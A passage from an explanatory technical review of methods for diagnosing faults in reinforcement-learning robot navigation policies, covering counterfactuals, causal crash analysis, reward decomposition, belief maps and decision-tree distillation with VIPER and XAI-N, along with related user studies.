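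The training scenes may have offered more open routes on the left, though a large imbalance is less likely because the researchers generated the scenes at random. A few lucky left turns early in training may also have led the policy to try turning left more often and learn more about it. All of these causes could produce the same 100 counterfactuals. Shapley values for the same robot would not distinguish between them either, because they also describe only the finished policy.

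Training several policies from different random starting weights would help identify the cause of the preference. If some prefer left and others prefer right, chance is the likely cause. If all prefer left, the developer should check the training scenes and the simulator.

### Changing the actions instead of the scene

A fault can develop over several steps, so a developer may want to know which earlier action would have prevented it. With *ACTER*, the developer first defines failure, for example as a collision. The program then goes back a set number of steps from the failure and searches for a different sequence of robot actions that avoids it. Everything outside the robot's control, such as the movement of other vehicles, repeats as before.

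Every accepted sequence must avoid the failure. The program also favours sequences that change few actions, change recent actions rather than early ones, and would still work if the surroundings behaved differently. These aims can conflict, so the program returns several sequences that balance them differently.

One test of the method used a Q-network that drives a simulated car on a motorway. The network can change lane left or right, speed up, slow down or do nothing. It crashed in 247 of 1,000 runs. The program looked back five steps and found a sequence of actions that prevented the crash in 89% of these cases, changing 1.5 actions on average. When the other cars behaved differently, the sequences still avoided a crash 85% of the time.

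The simpler methods used for comparison picked one important action and tried random replacements. The best of them changed the action at the step where the Q-values were closest together, and prevented 53% of the crashes. Choosing the step where the network was most certain prevented only 15%.

The pattern reversed in a second task, growing a tomato plant. Changing the most certain decision prevented 90% of failures, while changing the least certain prevented none. Many plants died because the network confidently failed to harvest them in time. A near-tie between Q-values therefore does not reliably show where a run went wrong.

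For a navigation robot, the developer could define failure as making no progress for 30 seconds. The search would need to start from a point in the run where the robot could still escape, and a simulator would have to replay the run exactly. Suppose the search finds that three more left turns would have taken a stuck robot round a wall. The developer then knows that the robot could have escaped, and where its actions should have changed. But those turns would have worked whether the robot got stuck because it lacked memory or because its Q-values were wrong, so they do not identify the cause.

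### Which obstacles caused a crash

When a robot crashes in a cluttered room, the developer may also want to know which objects contributed to the crash. Removing objects one at a time has the same weakness as changing single laser readings. If either of two objects is enough to cause the crash, the robot will still crash when only one is removed. Actual causality, a mathematical theory of what caused a particular past event, can handle such cases.

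*Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to a simulated self-driving car. A neural network uses laser scans to steer the car along a track with circular obstacles. To explain a crash, a program removes obstacles and reruns the simulation. A set of obstacles is a sufficient explanation if the crash still happens when only those obstacles remain, but not when any one of them is also removed.

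The researchers also restricted explanations to obstacles that the car's laser detected before the crash, since the others could not have affected its steering. They required the car to fail in the same way, which in their tests meant hitting the same obstacle. Without this requirement, the program could remove the real cause, record another crash further along the track and wrongly classify the removed obstacle as irrelevant.

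Across 32 crashes on tracks with 6 to 15 obstacles, the median explanation contained only two or three obstacles. On tracks with 15 obstacles, trying every combination took a median of 1,152 simulation runs. An alternative search began with 200 random trials to estimate which obstacles mattered most, and needed 399 runs in total. With six obstacles, however, trying every combination was quicker.

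A sufficient explanation helps a developer reproduce a crash but may not show how to prevent it. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) therefore also looks for a necessary explanation, a minimal set of obstacles whose removal changes the outcome. In one of its examples, obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to cause the crash, but so are obstacles 1, 5 and 6. Removing obstacle 3 alone does not prevent the crash, because obstacle 1 can take its place. Removing both 1 and 3 does, although the two could not have caused the crash by themselves.

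This also improves the search for counterfactuals, because the program can move only the obstacles in a necessary explanation. In two driving simulators, the resulting scenes were closer to the original in almost every setting than those from random search or from DeCaF, an earlier method that learns from passing and failing runs. On one narrow track with 19 obstacles, the average distance was 0.42, compared with 0.67 for DeCaF and 1.03 for random search. However, a removal counts under the definition even if the car then hits a different obstacle, so a developer should check that the changed run succeeds.

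Removing an obstacle is a drastic change, and it can make very different obstacles look equally important. *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) moves obstacles as well. It gives each one a responsibility score of

1 / (1 + d)

where d is the size of the smallest change to the scene that involves this obstacle and avoids the crash. In one crash, removing any one of five obstacles was enough, so all five scored 1 under the older measure. With the new measure, their estimated scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.90. The three highest scores belonged to the three obstacles that were sufficient to cause the crash.

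These methods need only a simulator and a definition of failure, so they would also work on a Q-network that freezes among furniture. A developer could remove chairs until only those that cause the freeze remain, leaving a much simpler scene to investigate. People walking around would be harder to handle, because the tests used only stationary obstacles.

### Whether counterfactuals help people find a fault

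Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, tested whether people could use counterfactuals to identify a flawed agent. They trained two agents to play Space Invaders, in which the player's ship shoots at descending aliens. One agent could not see its own ship. The two agents scored similarly, and their behaviour on video did not reveal the flaw.

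Sixty non-experts in machine learning watched a video of each agent and guessed which agent was flawed. They then studied ten counterfactuals for each agent and guessed again. Half the participants saw game images that a neural network had redrawn with small changes meant to alter the agent's action. The others saw similar images from recorded games in which the agent had acted differently.

| Type of counterfactual | Correct before | Correct after | Named the flaw afterwards |
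|---|---|---|---|
| Redrawn image | 17 of 30 | 27 of 30 | 60% |
| Similar recorded image | 19 of 30 | 14 of 30 | 17% |

Nobody had named the flaw before seeing the counterfactuals. The redrawn images revealed it because they never moved the flawed agent's ship. The recorded images often differed from the original in many ways, and some did move the ship. This is a practical reason to keep a counterfactual close to the real scene. The drop from 19 to 14 correct answers was not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that these images made people worse at the task.

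A later test casts doubt on whether the redrawn images work as counterfactuals. In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) gave such images to five agents, including the two from the Space Invaders study. The agents chose the intended action only 17% to 28% of the time. The test may have been too harsh, because the agents needed four successive frames and received the same image four times, which removed any sign of movement. But under the same conditions, the agents chose the intended action 46% to 70% of the time when given images from Huber and colleagues' own method.

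The participants had therefore found a real flaw using images that mostly failed to change the action. Huber and colleagues suggest that the redrawing method leaves irrelevant objects unchanged, which is enough to reveal that an agent cannot see something. The method would be less useful for finding how far an obstacle must move before a robot turns. Remman and Lekkas's method avoids this problem because it runs the policy on every candidate scan.

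Huber and colleagues also tested whether counterfactuals help people understand what an agent has learned to pursue. They trained three Pac-Man agents with different rewards, two of them as Q-networks. People who saw the researchers' counterfactuals identified the most important object for 1.65 of the three agents on average, compared with 0.8 for people who saw none, but they were no better at choosing which agent would score more points or survive longer.

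The user study in *ACTER* was less encouraging. Sixty non-experts studied ten motorway crashes. Half saw which earlier action to change and what to do instead, while the others saw only which action to change. Both groups then diagnosed nine new crashes without help, and each identified the right action about 42% of the time. One group found a correct replacement in only 17% of cases and the other in 18.5%, which was not a significant difference.

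The people who had seen the full counterfactuals were nevertheless significantly more confident that they understood the agent. Experienced developers might do better, but they could test their understanding the same way, by predicting what the robot will do in new scenes before running the policy.

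## Asking what the robot expected to gain: Q-values, reward parts and intended outcomes

Counterfactuals show which change to a scene would have made the robot act differently, but not what it expected to gain from each action. For a Q-network, the simplest way to see this is to compare the Q-values. If a robot stops in front of a doorway with Q-values of 2.4 for stopping, 2.3 for driving forward and −6.0 for turning round, then by the network's estimate driving forward was almost as good as stopping, and turning round was much worse.

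Q-values are hard to interpret because they are amounts of reward. A Q-value of 2.3, for example, could mean that the robot will probably arrive much later or that it has a small chance of arriving soon.

### Converting Q-values into probabilities of success

In *Explainable robotic systems*, Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues (2020) proposed explaining a robot's action by its probability of completing the task. Their simulated robot had to reach a table by either of two symmetrical routes through a set of rooms. At each step it could go through the left door or the right door, or stay where it was. The rooms had exits that ended the run in failure. The reward was 1 for success and −1 for failure, and the discount factor was 0.9. The researchers trained 20 robots with Sarsa, the relative of Q-learning that Vamplew used on the Mindstorms robot, and averaged the results.

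They estimated the probability of success in three ways:

- The memory-based method records every pair of room and action. It divides the number of times a pair occurred in successful runs by the number of times it occurred at all. The memory it needs grows with every run.
- The learning-based method keeps a second table, which it updates in the same way as the Q-values but without discounting. In place of the reward, it uses a signal of 1 when the robot completes the task and 0 otherwise.
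- The introspection-based method calculates the probability directly from the Q-value and needs no extra memory.

The third method assumes that the only reward is R, at the end of a successful run, so that a Q-value is R discounted n times:

Q(s, a) ≈ R × γⁿ

The number of steps to the goal is then the logarithm of Q/R to the base γ. Cruz and colleagues rescaled this distance to resemble the results of the other two methods, which gave

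probability ≈ 1 + ½ log₁₀(Q/R)

with results below 0 set to 0 and results above 1 set to 1. For a Q-value of 0.621 and a final reward of 1, the formula gives 89.7%. If a share σ of the robot's movements go astray, the result is multiplied by 1 − σ.

After 50 training runs, the memory-based method gave a probability of 70.5% for the right door, 48.1% for the left door and 64.2% for staying. The routes were equally good, but the robots had more experience with the right one. By 300 runs the three probabilities were similar. The researchers then treated the memory-based results as the standard and measured how much the other methods' results differed from them. As a control, they added random noise to the memory-based results.

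| Method | Mean squared error, reliable movements | Mean squared error, 10% of movements random |
|---|---|---|
| Learning-based | 0.0110 to 0.0178 | 0.0153 to 0.0171 |
| Introspection-based | 0.0065 to 0.0095 | 0.0045 to 0.0068 |
| Memory-based with added noise | 0.0187 to 0.0245 | 0.0166 to 0.0271 |

An error of 0.0065 corresponds to a typical gap of about 8 percentage points, and 0.0178 to about 13. With random movements, the learning-based estimate for the right door was slightly further from the standard than the noisy control was. The standard is also imperfect because it counts failures from early in training that the fully trained robot might no longer make.

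### Where the conversion breaks down

The formula converts distance to the goal into a probability of success, but a robot can be more certain of reaching a distant goal than a near one. A robot that is certain to arrive, but whose reward is discounted over ten steps, has a Q-value of 0.35, which the formula converts to 77%. A robot with a 50% chance of immediate success and no penalty for failure has a Q-value of 0.5, which becomes 85%. The formula therefore gives the robot that fails half the time a higher probability of success than the one that always arrives.

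Most navigation rewards contain terms besides the reward for arriving. The oscillating robot that earned a bonus for each turn towards its goal had a return of about 25, although arriving was worth only 10. The formula gives that robot a 100% probability of success, even though it never arrives. The learning-based method would give a probability close to zero, because its signal excludes the bonuses. A high Q-value alongside a low learned probability of success is therefore a useful warning that the reward is wrong.

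Negative Q-values cause a further problem because they have no logarithm. In *Introspection-based Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Episodic and Non-episodic Scenarios*, Schroeter, Cruz and Wermter (2022) had this problem with a simulated drone that used a deep Q-network to find a mailbox. They rescaled the Q-values in each state so that the lowest became 0 and the highest came close to the maximum reward. This produced explanations such as a 97% chance of success for moving left and 88% for moving right. But the highest value in a state converts to almost 100%, however bad it was originally. Schroeter and colleagues acknowledge that the method could still produce high probabilities for a drone that had failed to learn its task.

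In *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios* (Cruz, Young and colleagues, 2022), people who knew little about machine learning found explanations based on probabilities much more useful than those based on Q-values. The study analysed ratings from 183 people on a scale from 0 to 10. For usefulness, the 84 who knew least about machine learning gave Q-value explanations an average of 1.94 and probability explanations 7.56. The 22 who considered themselves experts gave them 7.33 and 8.36. The participants did not have to find a fault or predict an action, so the ratings do not show that a developer would debug a robot better with probabilities.

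### Splitting the reward into parts

Reward decomposition keeps the Q-values in units of reward but shows where they come from. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, divide the reward into meaningful types, such as collisions and progress, and train a separate Q-value for each. The ordinary Q-value is their sum:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Qₖ(s, a)

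The robot takes the action with the highest sum of Q-values across the parts. During training, each part's target is its reward plus its discounted Q-value in the next state. All the parts must use the same next action, the one with the highest sum. If the collision part instead used the action with the highest collision Q-value, it would estimate the collisions of a robot that acted only to avoid them.

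In this made-up example, a robot turns left instead of driving forward. The smoothness part penalises abrupt movements.

| Part of the reward | Q-value for left | Q-value for forward | Left minus forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | −1.0 | −5.0 | +4.0 |
| Goal | 5.0 | 7.5 | −2.5 |
| Smoothness | −1.2 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Total | 2.8 | 2.1 | +0.7 |

The last column is called a reward difference explanation. Turning left is worse for reaching the goal and for smoothness, but the lower risk of collision outweighs both.

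With ten or twenty parts, such a list becomes hard to read. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore introduced the minimal sufficient explanation, the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages combined. Here the disadvantages total 2.5 + 0.8 = 3.3. Collision contributes an advantage of 4.0, so it is enough on its own to explain the choice.

A second set contains the disadvantages that make all of those advantages necessary. Suppose the 4.0 came from two parts, 2.0 for avoiding a collision and 2.0 for keeping a distance from obstacles. Neither alone exceeds 3.3, so the explanation needs both. To find the second set, a program removes the smallest advantage from the explanation, which leaves 2.0, and finds the fewest disadvantages that total more than that. The goal's disadvantage of 2.5 is enough by itself. The developer learns that the robot gave up progress towards its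 goal for two reasons, neither of which would have been enough alone.

Unlike the total Q-value of 2.1, the decomposition also suggests counting collisions as a test. If the penalty for a collision is 10 and the collision would happen almost at once, a collision value of −5.0 corresponds to a predicted 50% chance of crashing. The developer can put a simulated robot in the same place 100 times, make it drive forward, then let the policy take over. If it crashes about 50 times, turning left was sensible. If it crashes only five times, the correct value is about −0.5 and the network has greatly overestimated the danger.

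### What has to be in place before training

The separate Q-values have to be learned, because a developer cannot get them by splitting the output of an ordinary Q-network. Dividing the reward formula is easier. *TalkToAgent* (2025) uses a language model to rewrite the reward code so that it returns a list of named parts instead of a single number. This gives the parts of each immediate reward, but the contribution of later rewards to each Q-value must still be learned through training.

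Some rewards have no parts to separate. According to *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023), most robotic tasks have a reward that indicates only success or failure. The paper therefore defines sources of reward from properties of the objects around the robot, such as shape and colour. Navigation rewards usually have several terms already, but a term that mixes speed, turning and heading, like the one Quiñones-Ramírez and colleagues used, is hard to split into parts.

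*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* extends the approach beyond Q-networks to a broad class of actor-critic methods, including SAC. It uses the critic's separate estimates to diagnose problems while designing an agent.

### Weaknesses in a warehouse robot's policy

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Risk Mitigation in Human-Robot Collaboration Scenarios* (Iucci, 2021) applied reward decomposition to a TurtleBot in a simulated warehouse shared with people. A conventional planner steered the robot, and a Q-network multiplied its speed by one of 12 factors from 0 to 1.4. An earlier version was so cautious that it constantly slowed the robot. Iucci rewrote the reward in five parts: distance to obstacles, suitable speed, progress towards the goal, collisions, and turning towards or away from the nearest obstacle.

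Plotting how often each value occurred showed whether one reward part dominated the others. Four parts fell in a similar range, from roughly −150 to 200. Iucci deliberately set the fifth, the collision penalty, at −5,000.

In one scene, the robot was moving fast and turning towards a room's exit, with an obstacle in the same direction. It chose a factor of 0.9, barely slowing down, although a factor of 0.4 had the highest total reward. The advantages of 0.9 over 0.2 for obstacles and speed outweighed a large disadvantage for turning direction. The goal part was too small to appear in the minimal sufficient explanation.

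Iucci also counted how often the network chose the factor with the highest total reward. This rose from 16% of decisions early in training to 44% afterwards, compared with 8% expected by chance. After training, 62% of its choices were among the best three.

These comparisons probably show immediate rewards, not learned Q-values. A Q-network takes the action with the highest total Q-value, so the chosen factor would always have ranked highest if the plots had shown Q-values. A choice with a lower immediate reward can be correct if it leads to more reward later. The scene with the obstacle is therefore worth investigating, but it does not prove that the network chose badly.

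A verbal summary of the policy, produced with Hayes and Shah's method, pointed to another weakness. According to the summary, the robot kept the same speed when it was moving slowly and the nearest obstacle was at a safe distance, where speeding up would have been more efficient. Iucci suggested adding a penalty for this case. However, the summary includes only the most frequent action, so it made an almost even split look like a rule. In that situation, the network kept the speed in 32.7% of decisions, increased it in 31.1% and reduced it in 30.3%.

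The final robot used more varied speeds than the earlier version. Iucci says the explanations helped refine the reward, but also changed the available actions and the safety zones, so we cannot attribute the improvement to the explanations alone.

### Splitting the return by time

Reward parts show what kind of reward an estimate contains but not when the robot would receive it. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, illustrate the difference with a drone that can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 or down past four coins worth 1 each. With a discount factor of 0.95, the Q-values are 3.26 for up and 3.52 for down. Split by time step, they look quite different:

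| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |

Both routes pay 4 before discounting. The drone goes down only because the coins come sooner.

To produce such a list, the network needs more outputs. For each action, it predicts the next N rewards separately, plus one number for all the rewards after that. These numbers sum to the usual Q-value. In training, the target for the first number is the reward just received. The target for each later number is the discounted prediction one place earlier in the next state's list, because a reward three steps away now will be two steps away after the next move. For long tasks, each number can cover several steps.

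Towers and colleagues took existing Q-networks for three Atari games and trained new networks to imitate them while learning the longer output. This took about seven hours per network on one graphics processor, and the new networks scored at least as well as the originals. For debugging, though, the fault is in the original network, so a developer would have to check that the new one still freezes or circles in the same places before relying on its predictions.

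With 40 predicted rewards, a network playing Space Invaders predicted one every eight or nine steps, which fits how often the player can shoot. In Seaquest, a submarine game, choosing between firing and waiting only made a reward come slightly earlier or later, with no lasting effect. A saliency map can also show which inputs matter for a single future reward. In Breakout, the ball mattered most for the next reward, while the bricks mattered more for a reward 40 steps away. On a robot, such maps could separate the laser readings that contribute to a predicted collision from those that contribute to a predicted arrival.

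The oscillating robot with the turning bonus would be easy to recognise because its predictions would show a small reward every second step and no large one for arriving. Towers and colleagues suggest combining their method with reward parts, which would show the type and timing of each reward.

### A user study modelled on debugging

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, tested whether people could use such predictions to work out what an agent had learned to pursue. They trained four Q-networks on Ms. Pac-Man, rewarding each for a different goal: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life quickly. One hundred people saw explanations of single decisions and picked the agent's goal from the four options, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

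| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar past situation | 53.0% |
| Summary of the next 40 expected rewards, in words and a chart | 34.9% |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |

Most of the reward summaries' advantage came from one goal. In 50.5% of cases, participants identified the agent that was trying to lose a life, because it was the only one with negative rewards. For the other three goals, they did little better than chance. In the doctoral thesis *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making*, which covers the same survey, Towers (2025) calls the explanations about the future significantly more effective than the others, but this result is an average across goals, and the summaries helped little with most of them.

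Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy when people answered based on the next action, as very confident answers were right only 20.8% of the time. With videos, accuracy mostly rose with confidence, from 31.2% for unconfident answers to 60.3% for very confident ones.

The participants came from the general public, and some found the task or the explanations confusing. A developer who wrote the reward function would find a chart of expected rewards easier to interpret than they did. Still, the videos' success suggests that recordings from training are worth saving, since this takes few resources and requires no change to the network.

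### Why a Q-value does not identify an outcome

A complete list of expected rewards does not show where the robot would go to collect them. Of the works on expected outcomes that Saulières reviews, 16 describe future states and 10 describe future rewards. In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) use the term "intended outcome" for the future states behind a Q-value, and argue that no method can in general recover it from a trained Q-function.

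Consider a robot that drives forward to a junction with a door on each side. Behind either door, it would earn a reward of 1 on the third step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the Q-value for driving forward is

0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.9² × 1 = 0.81

The value is the same for both doors, so it cannot show which one the estimate is based on.

The theorem concerns problems with more than one optimal policy. Yau and colleagues prove it with a small example without randomness or discounting. From the start, the agent moves to an upper or a lower state and then chooses up or down again. Going up twice or down twice earns 2, while mixing the two earns 1. A tabular Q-learning agent that breaks ties arbitrarily learns that the start is worth 2. Both optimal routes are consistent with that value, so no explanation derived from it is guaranteed to identify the right one.

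One counterexample rules out a method that always works, but recovery can still be possible for some robots. If a developer has a complete and correct Q-table, a model of how the world responds and a single best action in every state, they can follow the best actions and see where they lead. But the theorem's condition is common in navigation, because a robot can often pass an obstacle equally well on either side.

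A neural network is unlikely to give both doors exactly the same value. One might have a value of 0.9001 and the other 0.8999, and the trained robot would then always choose the first. But the door with the higher value may have changed many times during training, in which case the 0.81 for driving forward would include updates based on both doors. Following the finished policy would not reveal that.

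The timing of rewards can be uncertain even without a tie. Towers and colleagues point out that their predicted rewards add up to the Q-value, but that the Q-value does not determine the separate rewards.

### Recording expected visits during training

The remedy that Yau and colleagues propose is to record the missing information while the agent learns. Alongside the Q-values, the program keeps a belief map, H, for each pair of state and action. The map lists how often the agent would visit every other pair afterwards, with later visits discounted. Each time the program corrects a Q-value, it makes a matching correction to the map:

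H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α [ 1(s, a) + γH(s′, a′) − H(s, a) ]

Here 1(s, a) is a map with a 1 for the current state-action pair and 0 everywhere else, and a′ is the action with the highest Q-value in the next state. This is the Q-learning update with 1(s, a), which records the visit, in place of the reward.

For the robot at the junction, the map for driving forward could look like either of these:

| State and action | Reward | Expected visits if training used the left door | Expected visits if training used both equally |
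|---|---|---|---|
| Drive forward to the junction | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Go through the left door | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Reach the goal behind the left door | 1 | 0.81 | 0.405 |
| Go through the right door | 0 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Reach the goal behind the right door | 1 | 0 | 0.405 |
| Sum of visits × reward | | 0.81 | 0.81 |

Yau and colleagues call a map consistent if multiplying each expected visit by its reward and adding up the results gives the Q-value. They prove that this holds at every stage of training if the Q-values and the map are stored in tables that start at zero, and if the reward depends only on the current state and action. The proof works because the two tables agree at the start and every update changes them in the same proportion.

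The predictions can be consistent and still be wrong. When a Q-value is wrong, the map shows the mistaken expectations behind it, which is what a developer needs to see. In one test, an agent learned blackjack from a small, fixed set of stored experience. Its map gave too much weight to going over 21 after drawing another card, which explained why it stopped drawing too early. A robot that freezes at a doorway because its training data contained too many crashes there would be a similar case.

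The guarantee does not extend to deep Q-learning, because a neural network starts with random weights. Yau and colleagues train a second network to estimate the map and report that it still gives useful results. Checking that the map's visits, multiplied by the rewards, add up to the Q-value is not enough to validate the map, since both maps in the table pass that check.

The size of the belief map's network is another obstacle. In Cart-Pole, the Q-network has about 67,000 weights, based on the published layer sizes, while the network for the belief map has about four million, even with only 162 states. A laser scan can produce far more states than that. The researchers say their method is best suited to small problems that are easy to visualise, and suggest recording visits to a few meaningful concepts instead of individual states. For a robot, these concepts might be "in the left doorway",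 "beside a person" or "at the goal".

### Whether running the policy is enough

A developer with a simulator might see no need for these explanations, since they can put the robot in the same place, run the policy and watch where it goes.

Simulating a trained agent shows what happens, which can differ from what its network predicted. Yau and colleagues attribute such mismatches to randomness in the environment, differences between training and testing, the use of stored experience, and systematic learning errors, such as the upward bias from taking the maximum of estimated Q-values. For example, simulating their blackjack agent shows the results of its choices, but not that it chose them because it overestimated the risk.

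When a robot stops in front of a doorway, running its policy only shows it standing still. The developer can force it to drive forward for one step and then let the policy continue. If the robot passes safely in 98 of 100 runs with an average return of 8, but its Q-value for driving forward is 1, that Q-value is clearly too low. The simulation does not show whether the network predicts a crash in the doorway or a long detour beyond it. Either separate Q-values for collisions and progress or a belief map would distinguish the two.

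Simulation is more informative when the average return matches the Q-value, because the developer can then log each part of the reward during the runs and use the averages to describe the trade-off between actions. This works on an ordinary Q-network without retraining. However, the averages describe the policy's actual results, which could differ from the network's predictions even when the totals match. For example, the network could expect too many crashes but also too early an arrival, and the two errors could cancel out.

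A belief map trained afterwards, with the finished Q-network held fixed, has the same limitation. It would show where the current policy leads, but not which experiences produced the network's Q-values. A developer who wants a record of those experiences has to set it up before training, because retraining would produce a different network.

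## Replacing the network with a decision tree that can be read and edited

A developer can build a surrogate policy from a finished network and a simulator to run it in, whereas a belief map has to be in place before training starts. The surrogate is usually a decision tree. Each branch compares one input with a threshold, for example by checking whether the front laser reads less than half a metre, and each path ends in a leaf that names an action. To find out why the robot turned left, the developer follows the path from the top of the tree to the leaf. If the action there is wrong, they can edit the tree more precisely than anyone can edit a network, by changing that leaf without affecting situations that lead to other leaves.

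A decision tree can either explain the network or replace it on the robot. A replacement should drive well regardless of how the network behaved, whereas an explanation has to reproduce the network's behaviour, including its faults. Much of the research is on replacement, and its results can mislead a developer who wants an explanation.

### How VIPER builds the tree

The simplest approach is to record the network driving the robot and train a tree to predict the network's actions. But small errors add up. A tree that agrees with the network in 98% of recorded situations will choose differently about four times in a run of 200 steps. Any of those choices can take the robot somewhere the network never went, where the tree has no examples. Li, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, cite a bound for this approach. If the tree errs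 at a rate ε in the situations the network encounters, its performance over T steps can fall short of the network's by an amount that grows with T²ε.

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced a method called VIPER that addresses this problem. It repeats the following steps for a fixed number of rounds:

1. Run the current tree in the simulator and record the situations it reaches. In the first round there is no tree yet, so the network drives.
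2. Label each situation with the action the network would take there.
3. Add these examples to the ones from earlier rounds.
4. Draw a training set from the whole collection, favouring situations in which a wrong action would be costly.
5. Fit a new tree to this set with CART, a standard algorithm that builds a tree one split at a time.

At the end, the program tests the trees from all the rounds and keeps the best one.

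Because the tree controls the robot, the examples include situations caused by the tree's mistakes. If an early tree steers too close to a wall, the next round of examples includes the actions the network would take to get away from the wall.

The fourth step uses the network's Q-values. The weight of a situation s is the gap between its best and worst actions:

w(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

Suppose a robot in an open room has Q-values of 3.1 for driving forward, 3.0 for turning left and 2.9 for turning right. The choice matters little, so the weight is only 0.2. In a doorway, the values are 3.0 for forward, 2.8 for left and −9.0 for right, because turning right would make the robot hit the frame. The weight is 12, so VIPER draws the doorway 60 times as often as the open room, and the tree uses more of its branches to get doorways right.

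A Q-network suits this method because it already outputs every number the formula needs. A network trained with PPO outputs probabilities instead, so Bastani and colleagues replace each action's Q-value with the logarithm of its probability. That measures how strongly the policy avoids an action, which may not match how much return the action would lose. However, if a Q-network underestimates the danger in a doorway, VIPER will draw too few examples from doorways, and the tree may choose poor actions there.

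Weighting helps because the number of wrong actions is a poor measure of how much reward they lose. In an example from Bastani and colleagues, a policy that differs from the network at a single critical step earns nothing, while another that differs at almost every step earns nearly the full reward. They proved that weighting gives a tighter bound on lost return than counting errors does, but the proof does not cover decision trees, for which VIPER is a heuristic.

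The weighting also produced much smaller trees. In the video game Pong, Bastani and colleagues imitated a deep Q-network that played perfectly from screen images. Instead of images, the tree received seven numbers, such as the ball's position and speed. VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes (branches and leaves) to play perfectly, while the same procedure without the weights needed 7,967.

VIPER's weighting is still imprecise because it depends on the worst available action, not the one the tree takes. In the doorway, turning left causes a loss of only 0.2 and turning right a loss of 12, but VIPER weights both mistakes equally. Li and colleagues instead penalise the tree by the loss each action would cause.

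They also tried fitting a tree to the Q-values, but it worked badly. In Cart-Pole, where the network scored 200, a tree of up to 63 nodes fitted to the Q-values scored 25.9, while one of the same size fitted to the actions scored 190.8. This is probably because Q-values vary far more between situations than between actions, so the tree uses its branches to capture differences that do not affect which action is chosen.

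### XAI-N: from 213 inputs to a tree

In *XAI-N*, Roth, Liang and Manocha (2021) used a decision tree to repair a navigation policy. Their robot, a small four-wheeled Clearpath Jackal, had to reach a goal among stationary and moving obstacles. Its laser took 512 readings across 240 degrees. They converted each scan into a fan-shaped grid of 10 columns and 7 rows, extending about four metres from the robot, and recorded which cells were occupied.

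The policy had 213 inputs. The grids from the current step and the two before it supplied 210 (3 × 70), the position of the goal supplied two, and the robot's previous action supplied one. Including earlier grids lets the policy detect movement. The six possible actions were driving straight ahead, driving forward to the left or right, rotating left or right on the spot, and stopping.

The original network, called the expert, was trained with PPO, using a reward that encouraged progress to the goal and penalised collisions, closeness to obstacles and oscillation. A modified version of VIPER then extracted trees from it. As described, the expert drives the robot while the examples are collected, so they would include few cases of how to recover from the tree's own mistakes.

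Each leaf of such a tree covers a box in the input space, with a lower and an upper limit for each of the 213 inputs. A program can therefore read off what the robot's surroundings look like at each leaf and check whether the action makes sense. For each of three faults, Roth and colleagues wrote one procedure to find the suspicious leaves and another to change them.

To correct **freezing**, the program looks for leaves whose action is to stop even though the obstacles are stationary, since waiting will not clear the way. For each grid cell, it compares the leaf's limits across the three time steps to see whether anything moves there. If fewer cells than a chosen number show movement, it flags the leaf and replaces the stop with a rotation, to the left if most of the obstacles are on the right, and otherwise to the right.

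A leaf can cover both still and moving obstacles, and the program treats such a leaf as one for still obstacles if its limits are the same at all three steps. The edit can therefore also remove a sensible stop in front of someone walking past.

Oscillation involves several decisions, so the program cannot detect it from the limits of a single leaf. It runs the tree in the simulator, keeps a short history of situations and actions, and flags every leaf involved when the history shows an oscillation. The repair adds four slower versions of the existing movements. The program can either give the whole leaf a slower action or split the leaf in two, so that the robot slows down only in situations like those in which it oscillated.

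**Blocking.** In a separate simulation, the agent had to find and follow a person in a warehouse, and it sometimes stood in their way. The program flags leaves where little is moving and the action does not take the robot forward. The new action is to drive forward if the cells ahead are clear, and otherwise to rotate away from the side with more obstacles. This procedure makes the robot seek open space without identifying a person, on the assumption that this will usually get it out of the way.

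### What the edits achieved

Roth and colleagues tested the oscillation repair in a scenario that none of the policies had seen in training.

| Policy | Runs with a crash | Runs with oscillation | Average length of oscillation | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO network | 0% | 100% | 8.07 m | 0.226 |
| Extracted tree | 67% | 95% | 1.73 m | −0.276 |
| Tree after editing | 4% | 6% | 1.33 m | 0.241 |

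The network oscillated in every run, for most of a path that averaged 9.94 metres, even though its reward penalised oscillation. After the program changed 11 nodes, the edited tree oscillated in only 6% of runs. In this test, the program gave whole leaves a slower action and did not split any.

The extracted tree, however, crashed in two thirds of its runs, while the network never crashed. Roth and colleagues attribute the crashes to the tree's imperfect imitation of the network. The tree also oscillated over a much shorter distance than the network, perhaps partly because runs that end in a crash leave less time to oscillate.

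Editing then reduced the crashes to 4%, although preventing them was not the purpose of the repair. Slower movements probably gave the robot more time to react, but the study did not test this. A developer could test it by reducing the speeds in 11 other leaves. If crashes fell just as much, the benefit would come from driving slowly rather than from finding the right leaves.

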